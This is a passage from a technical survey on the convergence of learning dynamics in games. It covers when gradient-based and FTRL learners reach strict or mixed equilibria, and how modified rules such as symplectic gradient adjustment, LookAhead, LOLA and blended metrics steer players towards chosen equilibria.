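The argument does not apply to strict equilibria because their scores can go to infinity. Suppose every other action gives its player a payoff at least c lower at the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, the gap is still at least c/2, so the equilibrium action's lead in score over each other action grows by at least c/2 per unit of time. Under exponential weights, the probability of each other action then falls at least as fast as e^(−ct/2). The set of possible scores keeps its volume as it moves toward infinity, but the corresponding set of strategies shrinks to a point.

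### What noise changes

*Survival of the strictest* extends the result to discrete rounds and noisy estimates. It proves that an equilibrium is stable and attracting with high probability exactly when it is strict, whether players see what each of their actions would have earned or only the payoff they received.

Mixed equilibria fail this test because noise pushes play away from them. If play stays within a small distance ε of a mixed equilibrium, the difference between the scores of two actions in use can change by at most about a constant times ε per round. But noise sometimes changes it by an amount that does not depend on ε, so play leaves that neighbourhood. This argument is less informative than it looks, because the step sizes are fixed before ε is chosen. A single player who minimises x²/2 with noisy gradients would fail the same test at x = 0.

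Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, give stronger evidence against mixed equilibria. They add continual random shocks to the scores in continuous-time FTRL, with penalties that become infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero. If the shocks push in every direction, however weakly, each player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. Play can converge only to pure Nash equilibria, so in a game without one it never converges.

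In matching pennies, for example, the players circle the equilibrium when there is no noise. A shock with mean zero is about as likely to push them inwards as outwards, but on average it raises their squared distance from the equilibrium by the shock's variance. Cauvin and colleagues prove a version of this for all two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. The expected time for the players to leave any region that stays clear of the boundary of the strategy space is finite, but the expected time until they return is infinite. They keep moving between nearly pure strategies rather than settling at the boundary.

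When a game has no strict equilibrium, learners may still converge to a set of strategies. For a set made by restricting each player to some of its actions, Cauvin and colleagues show that the set attracts exactly when every player who leaves it is worse off. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) gave an earlier discrete-time version of this result, but Cauvin and colleagues found a gap in its proof of convergence from a whole neighbourhood of starting points.

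More general sets can behave differently. In Jordan's game, where three players each want to mismatch the next, learners converge to a loop through the six joint actions in which the players don't all choose alike. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) constructs another three-player game, in which play drifts away from a set that no player wants to leave. Predicting the outcome there requires knowing how large the gains from deviating are, as well as which deviations are profitable.

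### Games with several states

In a stochastic game, a player's loss is not linear in its policy, because its behaviour in one state affects how often it reaches the others. The zero-trace argument still works at a fully mixed equilibrium if the players reach every state. All of a player's actions are equally good at such an equilibrium, so its loss doesn't depend on its own policy when the other players' policies are fixed, and the Hessian of its loss with respect to its own policy is zero.

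*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) shows that every fixed point of projected gradient play in a stochastic game is a Nash equilibrium, and proves local convergence to strict equilibria. Let Δ be the smallest loss from deviating from the equilibrium, weighted by how often the players visit the state where the deviation occurs. With exact gradients and any step size g, each step reduces the distance to the equilibrium by at least gΔ/2 until the distance is zero. The number of steps needed to reach the equilibrium exactly is therefore at most 2/(gΔ) times the initial distance.

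This happens because the pull towards a strict equilibrium doesn't weaken as the players get closer, unlike the pull towards the bottom of a smooth bowl. If a step would overshoot the corner, the projection brings it back exactly onto the corner. However, the theorem's guarantee covers only a small starting region, with a radius of about 0.0000016Δ for two players, two actions each, ten states and a discount factor of 0.9.

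The paper gives further results for Markov potential games, in which a single potential function changes by the same amount as a player's own loss whenever that player changes its policy. If gradient play uses small enough steps, the most that any player could gain by deviating shrinks to zero from every starting point. The strict equilibria are exactly the strict local minima of the potential, and every fully mixed equilibrium is a saddle unless the potential is constant.

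"Saddle" here means only that some points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium have a lower potential. For example, if three players share the loss xyz, where x, y and z are the differences between their probabilities and ½, then J is zero at the mixed equilibrium. The theorem about avoiding strict saddles therefore doesn't apply, but the equilibrium still isn't attracting.

### Reaching a pure equilibrium despite noise

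With noisy gradients, players who project after every step can't stay exactly at a strict equilibrium. Suppose a player chooses the probability x of playing a bad action with loss 1 instead of a good action with loss 0. Its expected loss is x, which has slope 1. At x = 0, if the player's estimate of the slope is too low by 3, the estimate is −2, and a step of size g moves the player to x = 2g. Errors like this recur, so the player keeps leaving the equilibrium.

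Giannou and colleagues avoid this with lazy projection, the simplest version of Mertikopoulos and Zhou's rule, in which a player plays the allowed point nearest to y, the running total of its gradient steps. In the example, with step sizes 1/t and errors w_t,

y = y₁ − (1 + ½ + … + 1/t) − (w₁ + w₂/2 + … + w_t/t).

The first sum grows without limit, roughly as log t. The second converges with probability one if the errors have mean zero and bounded variance, because the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. From some round on, y therefore stays negative despite later errors, and the player plays x = 0 exactly.

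The same happens in stochastic games with any number of players. The totals that project to a given corner form a cone that extends outwards from it, and the steady pull carries the total deep into this cone. Giannou and colleagues prove that players who start in a suitable region and take small enough steps reach a strict equilibrium after finitely many rounds with probability at least 1 − ε. This also holds for players who estimate their gradients from their own payoffs, although they still have to try random actions occasionally. At other SOS equilibria, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks only at a polynomial rate when gradients are noisy.

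The number of rounds is finite but can be large. With step sizes proportional to t^(−p), where p < 1, the bound grows as (1/c)^(1/(1−p)), where c is the smallest payoff loss from a deviation. At p = ⅔, halving c multiplies the bound by eight.

### Mixed equilibria that don't repel

In matching pennies, players who start near the mixed equilibrium stay at a constant distance from it, while in the coordination game they move away from it. The theorems on FTRL treat all mixed equilibria alike, but *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) distinguishes these two cases.

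Any direction that lowers a player's loss has the form −H_i⁻¹∇ᵢfᵢ for some positive definite matrix H_i. If the players move in such directions, their motion close to the equilibrium depends on H⁻¹J, where H has the matrices H_i on its diagonal. These matrices H are the metrics that independent learners can apply. H⁻¹J also has zero trace, so the equilibrium repels the players unless all eigenvalues of H⁻¹J lie on the imaginary axis.

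So and Ma call a mixed equilibrium pointwise uniformly stable if this is true for every such H. Local uniform stability is stronger and requires J to have the same property throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In matching pennies, J is the same everywhere and H⁻¹J has eigenvalues ±4i/√(h₁h₂), so the equilibrium meets both conditions. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game meets neither.

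They connect this to whether the players could do better together. A joint choice is weakly Pareto optimal if no other choice makes every player strictly better off. Learning rules ignore any part of a player's loss that its own choice doesn't affect, so So and Ma subtract that part and compare

f_i(x) − f_i(x_i\*, x_−i),

where x_−i stands for the other players' choices. This is the change in player i's loss caused by its own move, given what the others are doing. The equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal if no joint choice makes this quantity negative for every player. In the coordination game, if both players raise their probability of the first action by t, it is −2t² for each of them, so the mixed equilibrium isn't optimal. In matching pennies the two quantities always add up to zero, so the players can't both gain.

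Their main theorem is that local uniform stability implies strategic Pareto optimality in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The proof is simplest when each player controls one number and the equilibrium is at the origin:

1. Slowing some players down without limit removes their rows from H⁻¹J, so the eigenvalues for every remaining group of players must also be imaginary.
2. Nonzero imaginary eigenvalues come in pairs ±iω, whose product is ω². The determinant for every group of players is therefore at least zero.
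3. By a theorem of Moré and Rheinboldt from 1973, it follows that for any two nearby points x and y, some player k has (x_k − y_k)(ξ_k(x) − ξ_k(y)) ≥ 0.
4. Let y be the equilibrium. Then x_kξ_k(x) ≥ 0. Since player k's loss is linear in x_k, this product is exactly the quantity above, so player k doesn't gain.

So and Ma also write that a strategically Pareto optimal equilibrium must be uniformly stable. This is true for two players but not for three. In Jordan's game, the three players can't all mismatch at once, so no joint move from the mixed equilibrium benefits all of them. But the equilibrium repels plain gradient play, so it isn't uniformly stable.

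Strict equilibria can attract learners even when another outcome would be better for everyone. In one of So and Ma's examples, two players have three actions each and both receive 2 at a strict equilibrium, but another pair of actions would give them 4 each.

### Learning them by smoothed best response

A uniformly stable equilibrium doesn't attract players by itself, but a small change to the learning rule makes them settle close to it. Let player i's smoothed best response be the strategy x_i that minimises the player's loss plus βh_i(x_i), where h_i is a penalty like those in FTRL and β > 0 is small. In every round each player moves a fraction η of the way from its current strategy to this response.

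The rule is at rest at a smoothed equilibrium, which approaches a Nash equilibrium as β shrinks. Let H now contain the second derivatives of the penalties. An eigenvalue iω of H⁻¹J at the smoothed equilibrium gives the multiplier 1 − η − iηω/β, whose size is below 1 exactly when

η < 2β²/(β² + ω²).

The players therefore converge to the smoothed equilibrium if η is small enough. In matching pennies with an entropy penalty, ω is 1. With β = 0.1, η must be below about 0.02, and at η = 0.01 the distance to the equilibrium falls by about 0.5% per round. In the coordination game, H⁻¹J has an eigenvalue −½, whose multiplier is 1 − η + η/(2β). This multiplier exceeds 1 for every η when β is below ½.

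The penalty supplies the missing curvature. A smoothed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with losses f_i + βh_i, whose Jacobian is J + βH. In matching pennies J is antisymmetric, so the symmetric part is βH and the smoothed equilibrium is SOS. In FTRL, by contrast, the penalty provides no lasting curvature, because the scores add up over time while the penalty stays the same.

So and Ma prove that if a mixed equilibrium is locally uniformly stable and is the game's only one, players who start close enough converge to the smoothed equilibrium for any penalty. Getting closer to the true equilibrium requires a smaller β, and η has to shrink as β². After T rounds, with β chosen to suit T, no player could gain more than about T^(−1/2) by deviating, up to logarithmic factors. The result extends to equilibria in which players mix over only some of their actions, if every unused action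 is strictly worse. If an equilibrium isn't pointwise uniformly stable, there is at least one penalty for which the smoothed equilibria repel the players once β is small, whatever η is. The convergence proof assumes that players know their losses exactly, so it doesn't conflict with the results on noisy FTRL.

Mixed equilibria are therefore not all unlearnable, even for players without the extra memory of higher-order rules. But few of them are uniformly stable. For two players with

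J = [[0, B], [C, 0]],

the condition requires pᵀBq and pᵀCᵀq never to have the same sign, whatever p and q are. This is true only if B or C is zero, or if C = −kBᵀ for some k > 0, which makes the interaction zero-sum after one player's loss is rescaled. If each player mixes two actions, B and C are single numbers and only need opposite signs. If each mixes three or more, almost no game satisfies the condition.

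For a single penalty the requirement is weaker, because it involves only one H. In a two-player game, the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J come in pairs z and −z, so distinct imaginary ones stay imaginary when the payoffs change slightly. With three players who each mix two actions, H⁻¹J is a real matrix with three eigenvalues, which can all be imaginary only if one of them is zero. That requires det J = 0, so in almost every such game the mixed equilibrium repels smoothed learners under every penalty once β is small.

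## 2018 to 2026: learning rules built to reach chosen equilibria

Smoothed best responses make some mixed equilibria attracting by changing how the players learn. Since 2017, researchers have tried changing the learning rules for differentiable games in general. Some of the new rules aim to stop the players from circling, others to keep them away from attractors that are not Nash equilibria, and the most recent to lead them to a particular equilibrium.

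In most of these rules the players move from x to x − g u(x), where u replaces the stacked gradient ξ. If u is zero wherever ξ is zero, the eigenvalue test applies at such a point with K, the derivative of u there, in place of J.

### Reducing the rotation

Consensus optimisation, from *The Numerics of GANs*, uses u = ξ + λJᵀξ with a constant λ > 0. The added term is the gradient of ½|ξ|², so it pulls the players towards points where all their own gradients vanish. Symplectic gradient adjustment, from *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018), uses only the antisymmetric part of J:

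u = ξ + λAᵀξ.

Since ξᵀAᵀξ = 0, the adjustment is at right angles to ξ. In a rotating game it turns each step inwards.

In the game with losses xy and −xy, J equals A, and both rules give u = (y + λx, −x + λy). The eigenvalues of K are λ ± i, so the origin attracts. With λ = 1 and g = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the origin by 0.91, whereas gradient play multiplies it by 1.005. The gain is larger in the strongly coupled game with a = d = 1, b = 5 and c = −5. With λ = 1, symplectic gradient adjustment has K = 26I, so it reaches the equilibrium in one step of size 1/26. One step of gradient play, even at its best step size, leaves 98% of the distance.

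Consensus optimisation has K = J + λJᵀJ. If J is invertible, JᵀJ is positive definite, so every differential Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game attracts for every λ. But a large enough λ makes every other zero of ξ with an invertible J attract too. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* by Letcher and colleagues gives an example in which two players both minimise −(κ/2)(x² + y²). Then K is κ(λκ − 1) times the identity, so when λ is above 1/κ the players converge to the origin, where their shared loss is highest.

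*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) notes that the rule can also create attracting points where ξ isn't zero. This can happen even with one player, for example when the loss is x³. With λ = 1, u = 3x²(1 + 6x), and a player who starts just below zero converges to x = −1/6, where the loss still has slope 1/12.

Symplectic gradient adjustment avoids both problems. In a potential game, A is zero and the rule reduces to gradient play. In any game, the matrix I + λAᵀ is invertible because the eigenvalues of A lie on the imaginary axis, so u vanishes only where ξ does. The 2018 paper also lets λ change sign during play, giving it the sign of (ξᵀ∇h)(ξᵀA∇h), where h = ½|ξ|². A small adjustment then turns the step towards the steepest descent of h where S is positive definite, and away from it where S is negative definite. This controls only the angle of each step, and Letcher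 and colleagues note that it does not prove convergence.

Mazumdar and colleagues showed with counterexamples in 2019 that neither rule separates Nash equilibria from other attractors. In the game with a = 2, d = −1, b = 2 and c = −2, gradient play spirals into a non-Nash point. Symplectic gradient adjustment with λ = 1 reaches the same point without spiralling, because the eigenvalues of K are 7.7 and 1.3, both real and positive.

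The adjustment can create non-Nash attractors. If a = 1, d = −2, b = 3 and c = −3, the trace of J is −1 and the origin repels gradient play. The trace of K is −1 + 18λ and its determinant is always positive, so the origin attracts the adjusted dynamics when λ > 1/18.

### Attracting only Nash equilibria

Mazumdar and colleagues designed local symplectic surgery to remove this problem in two-player zero-sum games. It is the modified rule that learned all eight clusters in their small GAN. Leaving out a regularising term, the rule is

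u = ½(ξ + JᵀJ⁻¹ξ).

At a small displacement δ from a zero of ξ, ξ is approximately Jδ, so J⁻¹ξ is approximately δ and u is approximately ½(J + Jᵀ)δ = Sδ. The derivative K is therefore S. In a two-player zero-sum game, S contains only the players' own Hessians, so the point attracts exactly when both are positive definite, that is, exactly when it is a differential Nash equilibrium. Since S is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real, and players close to an equilibrium approach it without circling.

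The proof assumes that the loss has three continuous derivatives, that its gradients change at a bounded rate, and that J has no eigenvalue with real part zero at any zero of ξ. The adjustment must also never exactly cancel ξ, though adding a time-varying term removes this condition.

Inverting J at every step would take too much computation for neural networks, so the practical version keeps a second vector v, which follows gradient descent on |Jv − ξ|² plus a small penalty and so approaches J⁻¹ξ. The players step along ½(ξ + Jᵀv), with step sizes that become negligible compared with those for v. Until v settles, the players move much as they would under gradient play. In the two-variable game with three Nash attractors and one non-Nash attractor, they first circled the non-Nash point and then left it.

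The calculation that gives K = S doesn't assume a zero-sum game, so in a general-sum game the same rule would attract players to the zeros of ξ where S is positive definite, which are the interior SOS equilibria. It would drive them away from an equilibrium with J = [[1, 4], [0.2, 1]], which attracts gradient play but isn't SOS.

Mazumdar and colleagues give no rate of convergence. Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, proposed a rule that has one:

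u = [JᵀJ(J + Jᵀ + β) + E]⁻¹Jᵀξ.

E keeps the bracket invertible and vanishes at the zeros of ξ, so K is (2S + β)⁻¹ there. If a player's own Hessian is positive definite, β adds a constant b > ½ to the diagonal of that player's block, and otherwise it adds nothing. At a Nash equilibrium, a direction in which a player's own loss has curvature s then has the multiplier 1 − g/(2s + b), which lies between −1 and 1 for every step size g up to 1. Without b, a curvature of 0.1 and g = 1 would give a multiplier of −4. At a point where some player's curvature s is negative, b is absent and the multiplier is 1 + g/(2|s|), which is above 1, so the players move away.

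As printed, the paper requires the maximising player's constant to be below −½. With −0.6 and a curvature of 0.1, each step would multiply the distance to a Nash equilibrium by 3.5, so the sign must be a mistake. With the sign corrected, the distance shrinks geometrically near every differential Nash equilibrium. Convergence is slowest in the directions of strongest curvature, the reverse of gradient descent. At g = 1 and b = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.62 for a curvature of 1 and 0.995 for a curvature of 100.

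The theorem assumes that J and each player's Hessian in its own variables are invertible wherever ξ is zero, and that Jᵀξ is zero only at those points. The second condition is strong because Jᵀξ is the gradient of ½|ξ|², so |ξ| cannot have a local maximum. Even a one-player game violates it if the loss has two minima, since the size of the slope peaks between them. The paper's two-variable test game, the same one Mazumdar and colleagues used, also violates it, because its gradients fade to zero far from the origin and |ξ| must therefore reach a maximum somewhere.

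Gupta and colleagues also built a faster variant, SecOND, which first descends |ξ|² by Gauss–Newton, a standard method for least-squares problems. Once its steps become short, it switches to the rule above, which leaves the point if it isn't a Nash equilibrium. From 10,000 random starts in the test game, SecOND generally needed fewer iterations than local symplectic surgery or gradient play. On a small GAN with four clusters, gradient play found two of them. SecOND and local symplectic surgery found all four, though local symplectic surgery got worse with further training.

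Both guarantees are local, so the players may still cycle elsewhere. If the game has no local Nash equilibrium, neither rule has anything to converge to.

### A much faster second player

A learning rule that escapes every non-Nash point isn't always desirable, because some of those points are min-max (Stackelberg) solutions. Each strict local min-max point attracts gradient play if the second player learns fast enough. *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues, 2021) extended this local result to global convergence for a particular class of games.

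Player 1 minimises f(x, y), which may have any shape in x, and player 2 maximises it. For every fixed x, f must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality in y, so player 2 can't get stuck below its best response. Player 1 learns at rate g and player 2 at rate τg.

In this class of games, only strict local min-max points can be attracting, whatever τ is. The reason is simplest when each player controls one number and the Jacobian is [[a, b], [−b, d]]. The PL inequality rules out d < 0, and the theorem's other assumptions rule out d = 0. The determinant is d(a + b²/d), where a + b²/d is the curvature of player 1's loss when player 2 responds optimally. If this curvature is negative, so is the determinant, and the point is a strict saddle for every τ.

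For example, let f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y². The origin isn't a Nash equilibrium, since player 1's loss curves downward in x (a = −1). But player 2's best response is y = x, which turns player 1's loss into x²/2, and this is smallest at the origin. The trace of ΓJ is proportional to 2τ − 1, so the origin attracts the players when τ is above ½. Local symplectic surgery would drive them away from it.

To rule out cycles, Fiez and colleagues track

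Φ(x, y) = (1 − Γ)V(x) + Γ(V(x) − f(x, y)),

where V(x) is the largest value of f over y and Γ is here a number no larger than 1/7. The first term is what player 1 would lose against a perfect opponent, and the second is player 2's remaining room for improvement. If τ is at least κ²/Γ and g is small enough, Φ falls at every step until ξ is zero. Here κ is the rate at which player 1's gradient can change, divided by the PL constant. The avoidance theorem then excludes the strict saddles for almost every starting point, and an assumption excludes any others.

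As stated, the theorem needs a further condition that keeps the players' strategies from diverging to infinity. The function f = −x² − y² meets all the paper's assumptions, but player 1 can lower its loss without limit by increasing |x|, and the game has no min-max point.

The required ratio is also large. With κ = 10, τ must be at least 700, and player 1's step size must be below 1/(1400L), where L bounds how fast ξ changes. All the players' gradients fall below ε in roughly 1/ε² steps, but Fiez and colleagues prove no rate for reaching the min-max point.

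### Anticipating the other players

For general-sum games, Letcher and colleagues analysed two rules in 2018. In LookAhead, which goes back to a 2010 algorithm by Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser, each player predicts the others' next gradient step and computes its own gradient as if they had already taken it. To first order this gives

u = (I − gJ_o)ξ,

where J_o is J with its diagonal blocks set to zero. In the game with losses xy and −xy and g = 0.1, the players now get about 0.5% closer to the origin at each step instead of drifting outwards.

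The guarantee covers stable fixed points, which the paper defines as zeros of ξ where S has no negative eigenvalue and J is invertible. These include every interior SOS equilibrium and points like the origin of that game, where S is zero. Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead converges to any stable fixed point from nearby starting points if g is small enough. If some eigenvalue of J has negative real part at a zero of ξ, LookAhead converges to that zero from only a measure-zero set of nearby starting points.

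For small g, K = (I − gJ_o)J is close to J, so LookAhead can change the stability of a zero only if J has an eigenvalue there on or very near the imaginary axis. At other zeros it behaves like gradient play, so it can still converge to a non-Nash attractor.

Stable fixed points and Nash equilibria aren't always the same either. If the losses are x³ + xy and −xy, the origin is a stable fixed point, but player 1 can reduce its loss by lowering x slightly. If both losses are xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium, but S has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so it isn't a stable fixed point. Letcher and colleagues think learners should avoid this second kind of equilibrium, since both players can lower their losses without limit by moving in opposite directions.

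LookAhead treats the predicted step as fixed. In the newer rule LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a player also takes into account that its own choice changes the other's next step, and tries to shape that step to its advantage. This adds a shaping term −gχ to u, where player i's part of χ is

Σ_{j≠i} J_jiᵀ∇_j f_i.

The gradient ∇_j f_i measures how player j's choice affects player i's loss. It usually isn't zero at an equilibrium, so LOLA changes where learning stops.

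In one example, two riders on a tandem have losses (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Every point with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium, and the two losses there sum to zero. LOLA with g = 0.1 stops where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9 per rider, because each rider pedals harder, expecting the other to give way.

Stable Opponent Shaping multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, which it recomputes at every step as the smaller of two limits:

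- The first keeps the step within 90 degrees of the LookAhead step. If the full shaping term would reduce the inner product of u with the LookAhead direction ξ₀, the limit is a|ξ₀|²/(gχᵀξ₀), capped at 1, for some constant a below 1.
- The second is |ξ|² when |ξ| is below a threshold, and 1 otherwise.

Near a zero of ξ, p shrinks in proportion to |ξ|², so the shaping term doesn't affect K there and the rule has LookAhead's guarantees. If the rule converges and g is small, the limit is a zero of ξ.

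It reached the line x + y = 1 in all 300 runs of the tandem game. The theorem doesn't cover this game because J is singular on the line. But J has no negative eigenvalue anywhere, and Letcher and colleagues show that divergence is impossible.

They also tested the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Over repeated rounds, a player can make its cooperation depend on what happened last time. Each learner had five cooperation probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 300 runs, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping mostly learned tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and their losses were close to 1. LookAhead, consensus optimisation, symplectic gradient adjustment and gradient play mostly learned to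 defect, which gives a loss of 2. These four methods also reached equilibria, but only the methods with the shaping term were likely to reach the better one.

### Entering the basin of a better equilibrium

In May 2026 Shcherbinin and colleagues studied this selection effect directly by measuring how often learners enter the basin of attraction of an equilibrium that is better by some outside criterion, such as higher payoffs for everyone. They used Meta-MAPG, a policy-gradient method from 2021 in which each player looks several learning steps ahead. They split its update into the ordinary policy gradient, an own-learning term for how a player's current policy affects its own later updates, and a peer-learning term for how that policy affects the other players' later updates.

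Only the peer-learning term can be nonzero at a Nash equilibrium. With one step of lookahead, the own-learning term comes from minimising f₁(x₁ − α∇₁f₁, x₂). The gradient of this function is a matrix times ∇₁f₁, and ∇₁f₁ is zero at the equilibrium. The peer-learning term is −αJ₂₁ᵀ∇₂f₁, the same shaping term as in LOLA.

A small game shows how this moves the equilibrium. Let the losses be x²/2 − y and y²/2 − xy/2. Player 1 wants y to be large, and player 2's best response is y = x/2. The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). If player 1 adds a peer term of strength λ and player 2 follows its own gradient, player 1's adjusted slope is x − λ/2, and the players stop at (λ/2, λ/4). Player 1 is better off there because raising x leads player 2 to raise y. But with y fixed at λ/4, player 1 could lower its loss by returning to x = 0, so this point isn't a Nash equilibrium.

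In general, to first order in λ, the resting point moves by λJ⁻¹M, where M is the total correction at the equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore use a schedule they call shape-then-cool, in which the peer term steers the players early on, and then λ drops to zero or falls quickly enough for the sum of λ times the step size to be finite. If the players enter the region where the SOS inequality holds and stay in it, they converge to the original equilibrium with probability one. Stable Opponent Shaping achieves something similar by fading out its shaping term whenever |ξ| is small.

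Their main test is Stag Hunt, in which two players choose between hunting a stag, which pays most but requires both of them, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone. On a 21 by 21 grid of starting probabilities, 27.0% of starts led to cooperation under policy gradient and 42.6% under Meta-MAPG. A further test with 100 runs per method in each game separated the two terms:

| Method | Stag Hunt, cooperative runs | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative runs |
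|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| Both terms | 42% | 37% |

Larger steps don't explain the gain. When Shcherbinin and colleagues scaled policy gradient to the same average early step length, it still reached cooperation from only 27.2% of starts. Raising λ to 5 increased the cooperative share to 62.8%.

The theoretical evidence for a larger basin is weaker than the experimental evidence. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that the ball in which the SOS inequality certifies convergence grows if the correction points towards the target. Its radius changes from μ/(2L) to (μ + λμ_M)/(2L_λ), where μ_M measures this alignment. But L_λ, the rate at which the adjusted Jacobian changes, can also grow with λ, and the proof avoids this by using the same constant for both balls. The new ball also has a different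 centre, and a larger certified ball doesn't imply a larger true basin.

Cooling made no measurable difference in Stag Hunt. In 80 runs of each, 42.5% ended in cooperation with cooling and 41.25% with a constant λ. The cooperative equilibrium there is strict, so the pull towards it doesn't fade near the corner of the strategy square, which is probably why a constant correction did no harm. A constant correction would do harm at an interior equilibrium, like the one in the small game above.

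With neural networks the effect nearly disappeared. In a cooking game that requires two agents to coordinate, the peer-only method had the highest average score, 4.77 against 3.10 for the baseline, but the median was zero for every method and the lead came from a single run that scored 117. When the correction was switched off at a fixed time, none of 25 runs ended with a working policy.

### Keeping every equilibrium and changing the metric

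In October 2026, Mahesh and colleagues proposed a different rule, in which players follow x′ = −M(x)⁻¹ξ(x). The metric M(x) depends on the current joint choice. Like a fixed metric, it does not move any equilibrium, so the rule needs no correction for displacement.

The designer picks an equilibrium x_s for the players to reach and a rival x_r for them to avoid. A metric M_s keeps x_s attracting, and a metric M_r makes x_r unstable, which is possible whenever S is indefinite there. The rule blends the two:

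M(x) = w(x)M_s + (1 − w(x))M_r,

w(x) = |x − x_r|² / (|x − x_s|² + |x − x_r|²).

The weight w is 1 at x_s and 0 at x_r, so the metric M(x) equals M_s at x_s and M_r at x_r. In between, M(x) is a weighted average of these two positive definite matrices, so it is also positive definite. Where ξ = 0, the derivative of M(x) contributes nothing to K because it is multiplied by ξ, so K is M_s⁻¹J at x_s and M_r⁻¹J at x_r.

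In their Stag Hunt, each hunter picks a level of commitment to the stag from a continuous range. The two attracting equilibria are near (0.89, 0.64) for stag and (0.03, 0.34) for hare. From a 9 by 9 grid of starting points, gradient play reached the stag equilibrium 36 times and the hare equilibrium 45 times. With the blended metric, all 81 runs reached stag.

Any fixed metric that makes the hare equilibrium unstable also makes the stag equilibrium unstable. With two variables and det J positive at both equilibria, the sign of the trace of M⁻¹S decides stability. For any fixed metric, this trace is lower at stag than at hare, because the hunters' own curvatures are lower at stag and their interaction is the same. Besides varying with position, the metric must mix the hunters' gradients strongly. With the construction Q = I + t vvᵀ, t must exceed about 24 at the hare equilibrium, so the players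 move some 25 times as far along v as their gradients alone would take them.

In the second experiment, a version of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for randomising, gradient play has two attracting equilibria. In each, one player earns 2.04 and the other 1.22, and the equilibria differ only in who earns more. Swapping the players turns one equilibrium into the other, so J has the same eigenvalues at both. Mahesh and colleagues prove that any rule that computes its update from J in the same way for both players makes both equilibria attracting or neither. Such rules include symplectic gradient adjustment and consensus optimisation with a fixed λ. To make only one equilibrium attracting, someone has to decide from outside which player earns more.

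Gradient play reached the chosen equilibrium from 60 of 120 starting points, and from all 120 with the blended metric. A metric that rescales each player's gradient separately also worked, because five variables per player are enough to create a saddle.

These counts are empirical, since the theorem covers only small neighbourhoods of the two equilibria. The metric could also change the stability of a third zero of ξ. The designer must know x_s, x_r and J at each in advance, and a designer who knows x_s could tell the players to go there. The metric's advantage is that the players still stop only where their own gradients vanish, so the method suits conventions among agents that would otherwise compute their own equilibria. Mahesh and colleagues have in mind cars at junctions without signals and ships that meet head-on.

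### What the rules require

Gradient play needs only each player's own gradient. Almost every rule that improves on it needs more.

| Rule | What each player needs besides its own gradient | Extra computation per step |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus optimisation, symplectic gradient adjustment | The others' gradients and their dependence on its own choice | One or two products of J or Jᵀ with a vector |
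| Local symplectic surgery | The same, and a share of the vector v | A few such products |
| The 2024 second-order rule | All of J | Solving a linear system in all the players' variables |
| Timescale separation | A learning rate far from the other player's | None |
| LookAhead | The others' gradients | One product of J_o with a vector |
| Stable Opponent Shaping, Meta-MAPG | The others' gradients, their dependence on its own choice, and the effect of the others' choices on its loss | Several such products, or simulated learning steps |
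| Blended metric | Both equilibria, J at each, and the current joint choice | Solving a linear system |

Learning rules that use second derivatives remain practical for large networks if they need only products such as Jᵀv. Software can compute Jᵀv as the gradient of ξᵀv with v held fixed, which takes about as much computation as another gradient. Rules that solve a linear system in J are harder to scale, because J has a trillion entries when the two networks have a million parameters between them.

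An engineer training both networks of a GAN knows both losses, but independent players usually don't know each other's. LookAhead is the easiest rule for them to approximate, because each player can estimate the others' next steps from their previous steps.

The players must also be willing to follow the rule. Letcher and colleagues note that under symplectic gradient adjustment a player may act against its own interest for the sake of stability. Sometimes the players converge even if only one of them follows the rule. In the game with losses xy and −xy, if only player 1 uses the adjustment, K is [[λ, 1], [−1, 0]]. Its eigenvalues have positive real part, so both players converge.

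Selection by metric can depend on one particular player using the modified update. At the equilibrium with J = [[1, 4], [0.2, 1]], the update matrix Q = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] drives the players away. If only player 1 returns to its plain gradient, the trace of K is −1 and the equilibrium still repels them. If only player 2 does, K becomes [[1.8, 7], [0.2, 1]], with trace 2.8 and determinant 0.4, and the equilibrium that the designer wanted to exclude attracts them again.

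## 2021 to 2026: why no learning rule converges in every game

Each of the modified learning rules converges in some games where gradient play does not, but none is guaranteed to converge in every game. Since 2020, several theorems have shown that no rule can have this guarantee without giving up some seemingly modest property. Gradient play can fail to converge even in a game with exactly one Nash equilibrium.

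### One equilibrium that attracts almost nobody

Three players stand in a ring, and each chooses one number. Player i's loss depends on its own number and the next player's:

f_i = x_i²/2 + x_i⁴/4 + b x_i x_{i+1},

where b > 0 and player 1 comes after player 3.

Player i's own gradient is x_i + x_i³ + b x_{i+1}. Where all three gradients are zero, x_{i+1} = −(x_i + x_i³)/b, so any nonzero number is followed by one of the opposite sign. After three sign changes, x₁ would have the opposite sign to itself, so all three numbers must be zero. Each loss is strictly convex in its player's own number, so the Nash equilibria are exactly the zeros of ξ, and the origin is the only Nash equilibrium.

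The game Jacobian there is J = [[1, b, 0], [0, 1, b], [b, 0, 1]], with eigenvalues

1 + b and 1 − b/2 ± i(√3/2)b.

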